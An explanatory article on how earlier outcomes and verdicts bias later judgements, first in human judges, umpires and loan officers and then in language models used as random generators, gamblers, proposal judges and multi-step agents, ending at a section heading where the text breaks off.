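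The effect depended most on how uncertain the case was. It was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. Chen and colleagues explain this by treating a decision as a mix of what the person expected and what the case shows. When the case is clear, the expectation has little influence. Good evidence can therefore reduce mistakes even in someone who still believes that streaks are unlikely. Experience may work in the same way, since judges with more than eight years on the job alternated less.

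The 23-point effect among moderate officers fell to about 5 points when pay depended on accuracy. Under flat pay, the loan officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad. Under the strictest scheme, they earned 50 rupees for approving a good loan and lost 100 for approving a bad one.

In the loan experiment, most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one slightly less likely to be good. An officer who had worked this out would have been right to alternate. Chen and colleagues doubt that any officer noticed the pattern, because the experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool. Officers who knew the pattern also should have alternated most when accuracy paid best, but in fact alternation was most common when accuracy paid least.

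Quotas don't seem to explain the decisions of judges and umpires, whose latest decision influenced them more than the one before it. A judge who allows herself a certain number of grants should care how many she has made recently, whatever their order. The loan data were too sparse to settle the point. Umpires alternated more after correct calls than after wrong ones, which suggests they weren't making up for bad calls.

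### Why contrast remains a rival explanation

Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a judgement shifts away from earlier ones. An ordinary application, for example, may seem weak right after an outstanding one. A judge affected by contrast would alternate between approving and rejecting even without a false belief about streaks.

A judge who commits the gambler's fallacy expects a weak application before she opens the file, while a contrast effect can occur only after she has read it. Court records contain only the decision, which looks the same under either explanation.

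Chen and colleagues tried to separate contrast effects from the gambler's fallacy by testing whether the strength of the previous case affected the next decision when the previous decision was held fixed. If judges contrast each case with the last, an outstanding application should hurt the next applicant's chances more than one that barely succeeded. If they expect a grant to be followed by a denial, both applications should hurt the next applicant equally. For judges and loan officers, the strength of the previous case had no reliable effect once the decision was fixed.

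This counts against contrast, but not decisively. The researchers could measure a case's strength only roughly, and the judge's decision may better indicate how strong she found it. A more general version of the gambler's fallacy also predicts that strength matters, because a judge who is surer that the last case was good will more strongly expect the next one to be weak. Among umpires, the result slightly favoured contrast, since they were a little more likely to reverse themselves after an obvious strike. The two causes may also work together, if a judge who expects a weak application reads it less generously.

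An experimenter could examine the timing directly in a language model by having it forecast the quality of the next case before seeing it in some runs, and judge the case as usual in others. If the forecasts alternate, a belief about streaks is probably involved, but if only the judgements alternate, contrast is more likely. The test would be useful because some language-model judges also alternate their verdicts, as the next section describes.

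### How one belief can produce both fallacies

People expect both reversals and continuations, which seems odd. In *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2002), the economist Matthew Rabin derived both expectations from one mistaken belief, that even a short sequence should resemble the long-run average.

Rabin represents this belief with an urn of balls marked heads or tails. A person who treats a fair coin correctly acts as if she puts each ball back before drawing again, while a believer in small numbers acts as if she leaves it out. If her urn starts with three heads and three tails, two of the five remaining balls are heads after she draws one head, so she puts the chance of another at 40%. After two heads, she puts it at 25%. This falling expectation of another head is the gambler's fallacy. Chen and colleagues use a version in which the urn refills after every third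 draw, and they point out that the error disappears with a very large urn.

The hot-hand fallacy arises when she doesn't know the rate. She now watches a basketball player who is either average, making 1/2 of shots, or excellent, making 5/6. She initially thinks both are equally likely, and the shots are independent. The player makes three in a row.

For someone who reasons correctly, the chance of three hits is (1/2)³ = 0.125 from an average player and (5/6)³ ≈ 0.579 from an excellent one. Bayes' rule then makes the probability that the player is excellent

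0.579 / (0.579 + 0.125) ≈ 0.82

The believer in small numbers thinks of an urn with three hits and three misses for the average player, and of one with five hits and one miss for the excellent player. In her mind, the chances of three hits are

average: 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.05

excellent: 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.50

She therefore puts the probability that the player is excellent at 0.50 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91. Because she thinks an average player would hardly ever make three in a row, she is too quick to conclude that this player is not average. After the urn refills, she puts the chance of a fourth hit at about 80%, when the correct figure is about 77%. In this example she only slightly overestimates the chance that the streak will continue, but the error comes from the same belief that made her expect tails after two heads.

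In this account, whether people expect a streak to end or continue depends largely on whether they think they already know the underlying rate. They expect reversals from a coin or a roulette wheel because they know the odds, but they read too much into a streak by a player or an investor whose skill they don't know. An agent unsure of its own ability is closer to the second case, which would suggest too much pessimism after a few failures. This account doesn't establish whether language models hold anything like the belief Rabin describes.

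### Random lists from language models

When a model writes a list of coin flips, its earlier flips are in the context and can influence the later ones. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models of the time to simulate a weighted coin. The prompt set the chance of tails at one of 13 values between 5% and 95%. The researchers collected 200 lists from each model at each value and kept the first 50 flips of each list.

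GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly produced about the requested share of tails, but that share varied less from list to list than it would with a real coin. GPT-3.5 also avoided long runs, much as people do when they invent random sequences. Bigelow and colleagues could partly reproduce its lists with a simple rule:

chance of tails = 2p − share of tails in the last five flips

Here p is the requested chance of tails, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. With a fair coin and four tails in the last five flips, the rule gives the next flip a 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 chance of tails, which strongly favours heads. The rule matched GPT-3.5's lists better than independent flips did, although the model also repeated certain patterns more often than the rule predicts.

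Some results did not look like the gambler's fallacy. When the requested chance of tails was above one half, most lists from the chat version of GPT-3.5 settled into repeating tails. At exactly 50%, GPT-3.5 and the later models mostly wrote lists that alternated almost perfectly between heads and tails, but this pattern did not dominate at 49% or 51%. A belief that tails was due should hardly depend on one percentage point, so the more likely cause seems to be a familiar way of writing out coin flips.

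Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Evaluating Binary Decision Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One prompt was "yes or no" and the other was "Answer randomly, yes or no". Each model wrote ten lists of 100 answers for each prompt. Between 50% and 53% of the answers were "yes", so if successive answers had been independent, "yes" would have followed "yes" about half the time. When asked to answer randomly, all three models followed "yes" with another "yes" 35% to 36% of the time. When the prompt was just "yes or no", the rate was 27% to 28% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo and only 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

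The 6% figure is the most striking but probably the least informative. The bare prompt included no instruction to be random, so a model that wrote "yes, no, yes, no" had not made a mistake. The lists meant to be random are better evidence, and they alternated less. Individually, 80% of those lists passed a statistical test of independence, so the pattern appears mainly when the lists are pooled.

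The same models were less balanced when they gave one answer per call. GPT-4 Turbo answered "yes" 98% or 99% of the time, and even GPT-4o mini, the most balanced, did so 32% or 43% of the time. The balance in the lists therefore depended on the models having their earlier answers in context.

Vidler and Walsh also report that GPT-4o mini's single answers depended on one another. This cannot be carryover, because each answer came from a separate call and the model had no access to the previous one. There is also little sign of dependence in the reported rates. With the bare prompt, "yes" followed "yes" 28% of the time, while 32% of all answers were "yes". A later run of the same test at several settings found no dependence. Separate calls are a useful check on the analysis, because any apparent effect of earlier answers points to a fault in it.

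Both studies measured generated sequences in which the history was the model's own earlier output, and neither varied any outcome. A model that alternates in such lists may be imitating what people write when asked for random answers, so the alternation is weak evidence of what it would predict for a real coin.

### What models state about a coin

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measured stated beliefs by giving 16 questions from the psychology literature to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The gambler's fallacy question described 150 tosses of an unbiased coin, the last of which came up heads, and asked for the probability that the next toss would be tails. The four largest recent models in the study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, each answered this question 100 times and were correct every time.

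This test was easy because the question mentions one head rather than a streak, it states that the coin is unbiased, and textbooks contain many similar problems. The last toss was always heads, so the test also did not compare different histories. Still, the result shows that large models could state the right probability at a time when other models were writing lists that alternated too much.

In a harder task from the same study, some models made an error closer to the hot-hand fallacy. Models that could read images saw a chart of 40 past values from a random process in which each value depended partly on the one before, and then forecast the next values. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, made forecasts that implied more dependence than the process had. They expected high values to stay high for too long. The larger models' forecasts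 were close to the true dependence. The smaller models' error is in the same direction as the hot-hand fallacy but differs from it slightly, because the fallacy concerns independent outcomes and these values were partly dependent.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten questions about beliefs, but on five of the six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, most of its answers were irrational in the ways human answers usually are. A model that estimates the odds correctly may therefore still bet more or less because of the last result.

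### Bets at a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine. The models were Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI. Each model played 3,200 games and started every game with $100. Bets won 30% of the time, and a winning bet paid three times the stake. Each dollar bet therefore returned 90 cents on average, so the best policy was not to play. Every bet was $10 in half the games, while in the rest the model chose its own bets, from $5 to $100.

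The prompt listed the earlier rounds and could also include the current streak, such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses". Lee and colleagues measured how the share of its remaining money that a model bet changed from one round to the next. When models chose their own bets, this share rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. With fixed bets, it rose by 10% after a loss and did not rise after a win.

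These figures rise after both wins and losses, but they overstate how much bolder the models became after a loss, because a loss leaves less money and the same bet becomes a larger share of it. A model that loses $10 of its $100 and bets $10 again has raised its share by 11%, which accounts for the rise with fixed bets. The effect is greater with larger bets. A model that loses $40 of its $100 and bets another $40 has raised its share by 67%.

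The researchers also counted every fall in the share as zero. If a model raised its share by 50% after half of its wins and cut it by 50% after the other half, it would have no tendency either way, but this method would give an average rise of 25%. The 28% rise after wins is therefore weak evidence that winning made the models bolder.

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gives more convincing evidence about losses. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70 and in 5% when it picked its bet once, at the start. When it could pick a new bet each round, with the same $70 limit, it went bankrupt in 85%. Its response to a loss depended heavily on whether it could change its bet. With a fixed bet, it usually stopped playing at the first loss, but when it could choose a new one each round, it played about 16 rounds.

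Even a clear rise in a model's bets after a loss would not show what it believes about the odds. The rise could come from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is due, or from an attempt to recover the lost money whatever the odds. Bigger bets after a win could come from a belief in a hot streak or from treating the winnings as money the model can afford to lose.

In their written reasoning, five of the six models mentioned recovering losses more often when they could choose their bets. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku twice wrote that a run of losses "suggests a potential cold streak", which is closer to the hot-hand fallacy. Only half the prompts stated the 30% win rate. Without that figure, a run of losses is some evidence that the machine pays badly, and so a reason to stop. A model that knows the rate learns nothing about the next spin from earlier losses.

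Of the language-model experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying outcomes, because chance decided each win and loss. But every outcome also changed how much money the model had, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having won or lost.

### How far the analogy reaches

Each of these tests involves a single process, such as a coin, a list or a slot machine, so the model has an obvious reason to connect one item with the next, even if the connection it makes is wrong. A failed database repair and a proposal about river sediment are not parts of one process. To commit either fallacy across them, an agent would have to treat both as results of a common cause, such as its own luck or ability. None of these experiments tested whether models do that, so they are not evidence of carryover between unrelated tasks.

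Research on people gives some reason to expect a weaker effect there. The judges' tendency to alternate nearly disappeared when one asylum case followed another of a different kind, even though the two kinds have far more in common than a database and a river. But models may differ from people in this respect, and the newest model in the studies above dates from 2025.

The fallacies suggest which way carryover might go. An agent that expected its failures to continue might decline its next job or check its work more often, while one that expected a reversal might take on a job it should refuse. If some models lean one way and some the other, the average across them could be close to zero even though most are affected, so researchers should report results for each model separately. How an agent would score someone else's proposal is harder to predict, because its belief that it is on a losing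 streak implies nothing about the quality of the science. It would give a lower score only if it also confused its own losing streak with the proposal's quality.

A model's outputs also differ from coin flips because earlier outputs can affect later ones by becoming part of the model's input. If errors in the context lead a model to make more errors, an effect known as self-conditioning, then its performance really is streaky. An agent that became less confident after a run of its own mistakes would then be partly right, for the same reason that basketball fans were partly right about the hot hand.

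## How earlier verdicts shift later ones in a shared conversation

Suppose a foundation has a model screen 30 grant proposals in one conversation. When the model reaches the sediment proposal, which is twentieth, its context holds the nineteen earlier proposals and its verdicts on them. These are much more similar to the new task than a failed database repair is. But if the standard is fixed, the earlier verdicts are no reason to accept or reject the sediment proposal.

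### Why people judge items in batches

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding give two reasons for judging items in a batch. A batch resembles a human review panel, where reviewers judge each proposal partly against the others. It also saves money, because the items share one copy of the instructions and scoring guide.

How much a shared conversation saves depends on how the application sends the items. With a 500-word scoring guide and 30 proposals of 1,000 words each, a single request containing everything comes to 30,500 words, while 30 separate requests come to 45,000. But if the user pastes in one proposal at a time, the application resends the whole conversation with each new one, and the total grows to about 480,000 words. This is by far the most expensive option, unless the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

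Earlier verdicts can shift later ones towards them, which is called assimilation, or away from them, which is called contrast. Suppose the model would accept the sediment proposal in 50% of runs with no history. Assimilation would mean that it accepts the proposal less often after a string of rejections, say in 40% of runs, and more often after a string of acceptances, say in 60%. Contrast would reverse the two rates.

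A history can also shift the model's decisions regardless of which verdicts it contains. If the model accepts the proposal in 65% of runs after rejections, 55% after acceptances, and less than 55% with no history, then both histories have made it more lenient, and the ten-point gap between them is still contrast.

### Verdicts on 30 research proposals

In Li and Ding's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 66.6% of proposals that came right after an acceptance and 73.0% of those that came right after a rejection, a difference of −6.4 percentage points (95% interval −8.9 to −3.9).

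This looks like contrast, but part of the gap would appear even if the model judged every proposal entirely on its merits. Each proposal occurs only once in a batch, so an accepted proposal leaves one fewer acceptable proposal among the rest. Suppose a model always accepts the same 20 proposals and always rejects the other ten. The chance that it accepts the next one is

after an acceptance: 19/29 ≈ 65.5%

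after a rejection: 20/29 ≈ 69.0%

The difference is −1/29, or about −3.4 points, regardless of how many of the 30 proposals the model accepts. The loan officers described earlier faced a similar pattern. If the model's verdict on a proposal varies from run to run, the expected gap is smaller, so this mechanism can explain at most −3.4 points. Li and Ding compare the raw gap with zero. Subtracting the −3.4 points leaves a gap of about three points, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

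Their statistical model gives better evidence, because it accounts for the quality of each proposal. In its simplest form, it is

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β × (previous verdict) + γ × (first in batch) + u

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 50% chance has log-odds of zero. The previous verdict counts as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The term γ applies only to the first proposal in a batch, because it has no previous verdict, and u accounts for the model being stricter in some batches than in others. Each proposal has its own quality, θ, so drawing each one only once no longer creates a gap. Without carryover, β should be close to zero.

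Li and Ding found a negative β for all three models. Gemini's was −0.53, which means that a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance. Claude's was −1.06, which would lower the same 50% to 26%. Claude's verdicts two and three places back also had an effect, so a proposal with a 50% chance after three rejections would have a 15% chance after three acceptances. These shifts are larger than Gemini's raw gap partly because they describe a borderline proposal. The chance would hardly change for a proposal that the model nearly always accepts.

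The statistical model also predicted new data well. Li and Ding collected another 100 batches from each judge and checked how often one verdict followed another at distances of one, two and three places. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the predicted 95% ranges.

This experiment varied only the order of the proposals. The model made the earlier verdicts itself, so the proposals it accepted were usually better than those it rejected. A negative β could mean that the model reacted to its last verdict, or that an ordinary proposal looked weak next to a strong one. As with human judges, the record of decisions is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

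### Relevance ratings after good and bad passages

In an older experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models to rate how well passages of text answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight passages that human assessors had rated 3 in one version and 0 in the other. The later passages were the same in both versions, and the assessors had rated them all 2. Researchers call the resulting shift in the models' ratings threshold priming, on the theory that the first passages set a threshold for the rest.

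When GPT-4o rated four passages and then four more, the later four averaged 1.08 if the earlier ones were highly relevant and 1.67 if they were irrelevant. With eight of each, the averages were 1.29 and 2.06. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models also rated later passages lower after highly relevant ones, at every batch size. The larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did so only in the shortest batches. With eight of each, it rated the later passages slightly higher after highly relevant ones, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

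The size of the effect also depended on the query. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 0.88 to 1.74 when the earlier passages were irrelevant. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, its ratings were slightly lower in that condition at two of the three batch sizes.

These results show contrast more clearly than the proposals do, because the later passages were identical. But the experiment varied the content of the earlier passages and left the verdicts on them to the model. The model also never rated the later passages alone, so the experiment cannot show whether relevant earlier passages lowered the ratings or irrelevant ones raised them. GPT-4o's ratings were closer to human ratings after irrelevant passages than after relevant ones.

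### A large study with conflicting signs

*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", did include a no-history baseline. The study collected 84,088 responses from 12 models to three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate for a forum, and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The model answered each item ten times in each condition.

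The study varied the earlier items and their verdicts together. The invented verdicts were accurate, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts also contained mostly bad code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals.

In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from its most common answer without a history. Chance would produce some of these flips, because when a model is evenly divided on an item, its majority answer can easily change from one set of ten runs to the next. Shifts were more than twice as large on items where the model's answers had been most divided (0.36 standard deviations) as on items where it had always given the same answer (0.15).

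The direction of the shift is harder to establish. Sid-Ali measured it with a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer, with history) − P(target answer, no history)

The target answer is "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced history, and "yes" after a mostly "yes" history. A positive score after a mostly "no" history should therefore mean that the model moved towards "no".

| History | Target answer | Reported score | Implied change in "no" answers |
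|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Balanced | "no" | −10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +5.3 points | about −5.3 points |

By this formula, every kind of history made "no" less likely. The models answered "no" about six points less often after mostly "no" histories than after mostly "yes" ones, which is a contrast effect. Yet Sid-Ali writes that histories push models towards "no" and that judgements move towards the prevailing verdict. The project's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, also lists "Assimilation, not contrast" among its findings. An earlier version of the paper, with 11 models, has nearly the same scores (−10.7, −9.7 and +4.9) and the same conflict between scores and stated findings.

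Individual answers in an appendix support the formula. When GPT-4.1 Nano saw each of five borderline comments alone, it answered "no" in all ten runs. After a history of mostly "no", it answered "yes" in all ten. In a separate test on code, the same model's baseline chance of answering "yes" was 13%, and histories of mostly "no" and mostly "yes" both raised it.

Another appendix fits the paper's prose better than its formula. To see how much unreadable answers could matter, Sid-Ali counted them all as target answers in the no-history runs and as the opposite answer in the other runs. By the formula, this should have made the negative overall score more negative, but the reported score moved almost to zero. The individual answers are more direct evidence, so contrast seems more likely, but someone should recount the "no" answers in the published data before relying on either direction. If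 the formula is right, the contrast on items Sid-Ali labelled ambiguous is large, about 17 points based on the paper's own regression coefficients.

Whichever sign is correct, the balanced history changed the answers almost as much as the mostly "no" history did, so most of the change came from having a history of judgements at all. Length alone had a smaller effect. On the code questions, 50 balanced verdicts shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's answers by 30 points, while 50 factual exchanges, such as one about the capital of France, shifted them by 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shifts were 45 and 18 points.

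This also weakens the study's conclusion that five one-sided verdicts anywhere in a history of 50 produce the full shift. Sid-Ali placed five such verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history, and found shifts of 36 to 39 points. But a balanced history alone had shifted the same two models by an average of about 38 points, so the five one-sided verdicts made no visible difference.

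Sid-Ali also had three models judge all 21 items for a question in a single conversation, sorted from good to bad. On average, the verdicts did not shift significantly from those given when each item was judged alone. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. In the main text, Sid-Ali attributes this rise to drift caused by the models' own earlier answers, but acknowledges in an appendix that a perfect judge would show the same rise because the items get worse.

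### Scores from a previous judge

A verdict in the context can also concern the item the model is about to judge. For example, applications that improve a text over several drafts may show the judge the last draft's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it.

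Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. Some prompts contained only the text and the scoring guide, while others added that the text was a revision. A third kind also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The previous score was therefore not evidence of the text's quality, but the prompts didn't disclose that it was random.

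Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown the previous score and its accompanying details than when shown only the text.

| Model | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | no clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no clear change | no clear change |

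The previous score was always below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score would raise ratings. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the score from the effect of knowing that an earlier attempt fell short. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average rating of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that it was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown a previous score. The rating was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, a higher previous score led to a higher rating.

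Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages that people had sorted into three categories for a company's compliance checks. When GPT-4.1 rechecked messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, it labelled 21.6% correctly without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw that label. For messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers invented a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw the invented label.

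Because these messages had known answers, the drop in accuracy shows actual harm. But a real earlier label is normally evidence about the item, so a judge would often be right to give it some weight. The mistake was giving too much weight to a source that was unreliable in this experiment.

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that feedback from readers or a previous judge raised scores in every configuration tested. Reader endorsements also made every model more likely to choose the endorsed text.

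### When each direction seems to appear

These studies suggest that the direction of the shift depends on what the earlier verdict was about. A verdict on the same item tends to pull the next one towards it, as the previous scores and wrong labels did. When the earlier verdicts are on other items of the same kind, contrast is more common. It appeared with the research proposals, most of the relevance ratings, and probably in Sid-Ali's study.

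A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can treat an earlier score for the same text as information about its quality, but compares a new proposal with others in the batch. A strong proposal makes an average one look worse, even when the instructions set a fixed standard.

The pattern is too inconsistent to predict what a particular model will do. The effect reversed in the larger Llama 2 model when the batches grew longer, and in Sid-Ali's study the small model Qwen3 4B shifted in the opposite direction from most others. The studies also used different models and prompts, and none compared the effect of an earlier verdict on the same item with that of one on a different item while holding everything else fixed.

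The failed database repair is neither a verdict on the sediment study nor another proposal that could set a standard for it. If it changes the score, the cause must be something more general, such as the presence of negative language or a history of failure. None of these experiments tested for such a cause.

### Fixes and what they cost

The most direct fix is to judge each item in a fresh context, which removes the earlier verdicts. In the example of 30 proposals, this takes about 48% more input than a single request covering all 30. Sid-Ali recommends it for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and suggests giving priority to uncertain items when the budget does not cover every item. The verdict can still be wrong, and a fresh context also removes comparisons that might help the model apply a vague standard.

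Sid-Ali also suggests mixing good and bad items when batching is unavoidable, but the evidence for this is weak. Mixing removed the rise in "no" answers during the conversation, but it would have done so even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones. The answers in the mixed conversations also differed from the fresh-context answers by an average of 11.6 points on the bias score, compared with 1.5 for the sorted ones. The smaller difference does not show that sorting is better, because shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the sorted conversations.

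Li and Ding tested a more systematic way of ordering items, called a Williams square. Each item appears equally often in every position, and each item directly follows every other item equally often. For four items, the square consists of four batches:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

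B comes directly after A, C and D once each, and the same holds for the other items. An acceptance can still lower the next item's chances, but the square spreads this effect more evenly, so that no item follows a strong one too often.

Li and Ding simulated the square's benefit for six items, one slightly better than the rest. With a simulated judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the square raised the chance of picking the best item from 46.7% to 47.9% with six batches, and from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18. Claude's verdicts depended heavily on position. Among equally good items, it would accept the first 91% of the time and the second only 42%. With a judge based on Gemini, whose verdicts depended much less on position, the square made no clear difference.

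The square uses no more tokens than the same number of random orders, but it requires at least as many batches as there are items. Balancing 30 proposals would take 30 batches and 900 verdicts, compared with 30 verdicts if each proposal were judged once. Fitting the statistical model to randomly ordered batches worked about as well as the square or better, but it also needs repeated batches.

The statistical model matters more for comparing groups. Li and Ding had the three judges assess links between research terms that two statistical methods had found, after human assessors had preferred one of the methods. Across 160 shuffled batches, a plain average of the verdicts matched the human preference for GPT-5.4-mini, was inconclusive for Claude and clearly favoured the other method for Gemini. The statistical model matched the human preference for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, and was inconclusive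 for Gemini. The results differ less because of carryover than because the statistical model compares average quality in log-odds. Two groups with the same average log-odds can have different acceptance rates if one is more varied.

Instructions in the prompt take less computation but are less dependable. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two with GPT-4.1, one telling the model to analyse the text step by step before scoring it and the other telling it to disregard previous scores. On a single summary, the previous score lowered ratings by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the instruction to disregard previous scores. Step-by-step analysis used 17.7% more tokens, and the instruction to disregard previous scores used 6.2% more.

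The warning worked better on the compliance messages. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time whether or not it saw a wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.6% when it saw a wrong label. A developer would therefore have to test such a warning on the task it is meant for.

In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to adopt one of ten personalities before rating passages. An emotionally stable personality reduced threshold priming in six of eight set-ups for each model. An open-minded personality reduced it in all eight for the larger Llama model but in only two for GPT-3.5. The researchers counted improvements of any size, and a prompt with no effect would improve at least six of eight independent set-ups by chance about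 one time in seven. They did not measure whether the ratings became more accurate.

For previous scores, a simpler solution than any of these prompts is not to show them to the judge. An application that needs the old score for its records can still store it. Leaving the score out adds no expense and makes the prompt slightly shorter.

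## How earlier errors and unrelated material affect later answers

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, even though its accuracy on the 69th step is still 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that real models do worse, because their accuracy on each step falls as a task goes on. Part of the reason is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes, which remain in its context, make it more likely to make new ones.

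### A running total that goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires almost no skill. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user gave one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the total was 40 and "apple" stood for −12, the right reply was 28.

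All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

As the task goes on, the context gets longer and accumulates mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format and controlled how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. A reply counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

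After an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, although the context stayed the same length. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate when the history contained errors.

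Reasoning before each answer did solve it, at least for the Qwen3 models. With their thinking mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training for this mode rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly, and because the software removes the reasoning behind earlier answers from the context. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the effect may be smaller in current agents than in this experiment. Telling a model to recheck its earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context sooner.

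Gemma 3 12B also kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it held, the longer it continued. But this task requires only the last total, whereas an agent repairing a database may need to know what it tried an hour ago.

In self-conditioning, earlier errors do affect later performance. The experimenters chose the earlier errors, so a hard stretch of the task cannot have caused both those errors and the later ones.

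This experiment differs greatly from a case in which a failed database repair affects a grant review. Every turn repeated the same task in the same format, and each total built on the one before. The context also didn't mark the wrong totals as wrong, so the experiment varied the content of earlier answers but not their recorded outcomes. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent may keep repeating a failed action only because it can't find a better one.

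### Agents that imitate themselves

Agents also repeat themselves when their earlier replies contain no obvious error. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call this conversational inertia. On their account, an agent treats its own past replies as examples to follow, much as it would treat examples in a user's prompt.

Their evidence comes partly from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. When a model was writing the tenth word of a reply, for instance, it gave extra weight to the words around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on the model's own replies rose steadily, while the share on the user's messages, which reported the results of its actions, hardly changed.

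Wan and colleagues also compared ways of shortening the history in eight simulated environments, including mazes, household chores and an online shop. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Cleared to the last turn whenever it reaches 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

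Adding a summary of the cleared turns made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B (68.8), so the benefit came from the clearing. But GPT-4o mini did better with its full history in both the household chores and the online shop.

Clearing the history removes examples to imitate, but it also shortens the context, so either change could explain these scores. The attention pattern suggests imitation, but it could accompany poor performance without causing it. The researchers also trained models to prefer the actions they had chosen with a short history over those they had chosen with a long one. The training reduced attention to the matching positions by more than 10%. With a full history, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama's did not improve.

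### Switching tasks in mid-conversation

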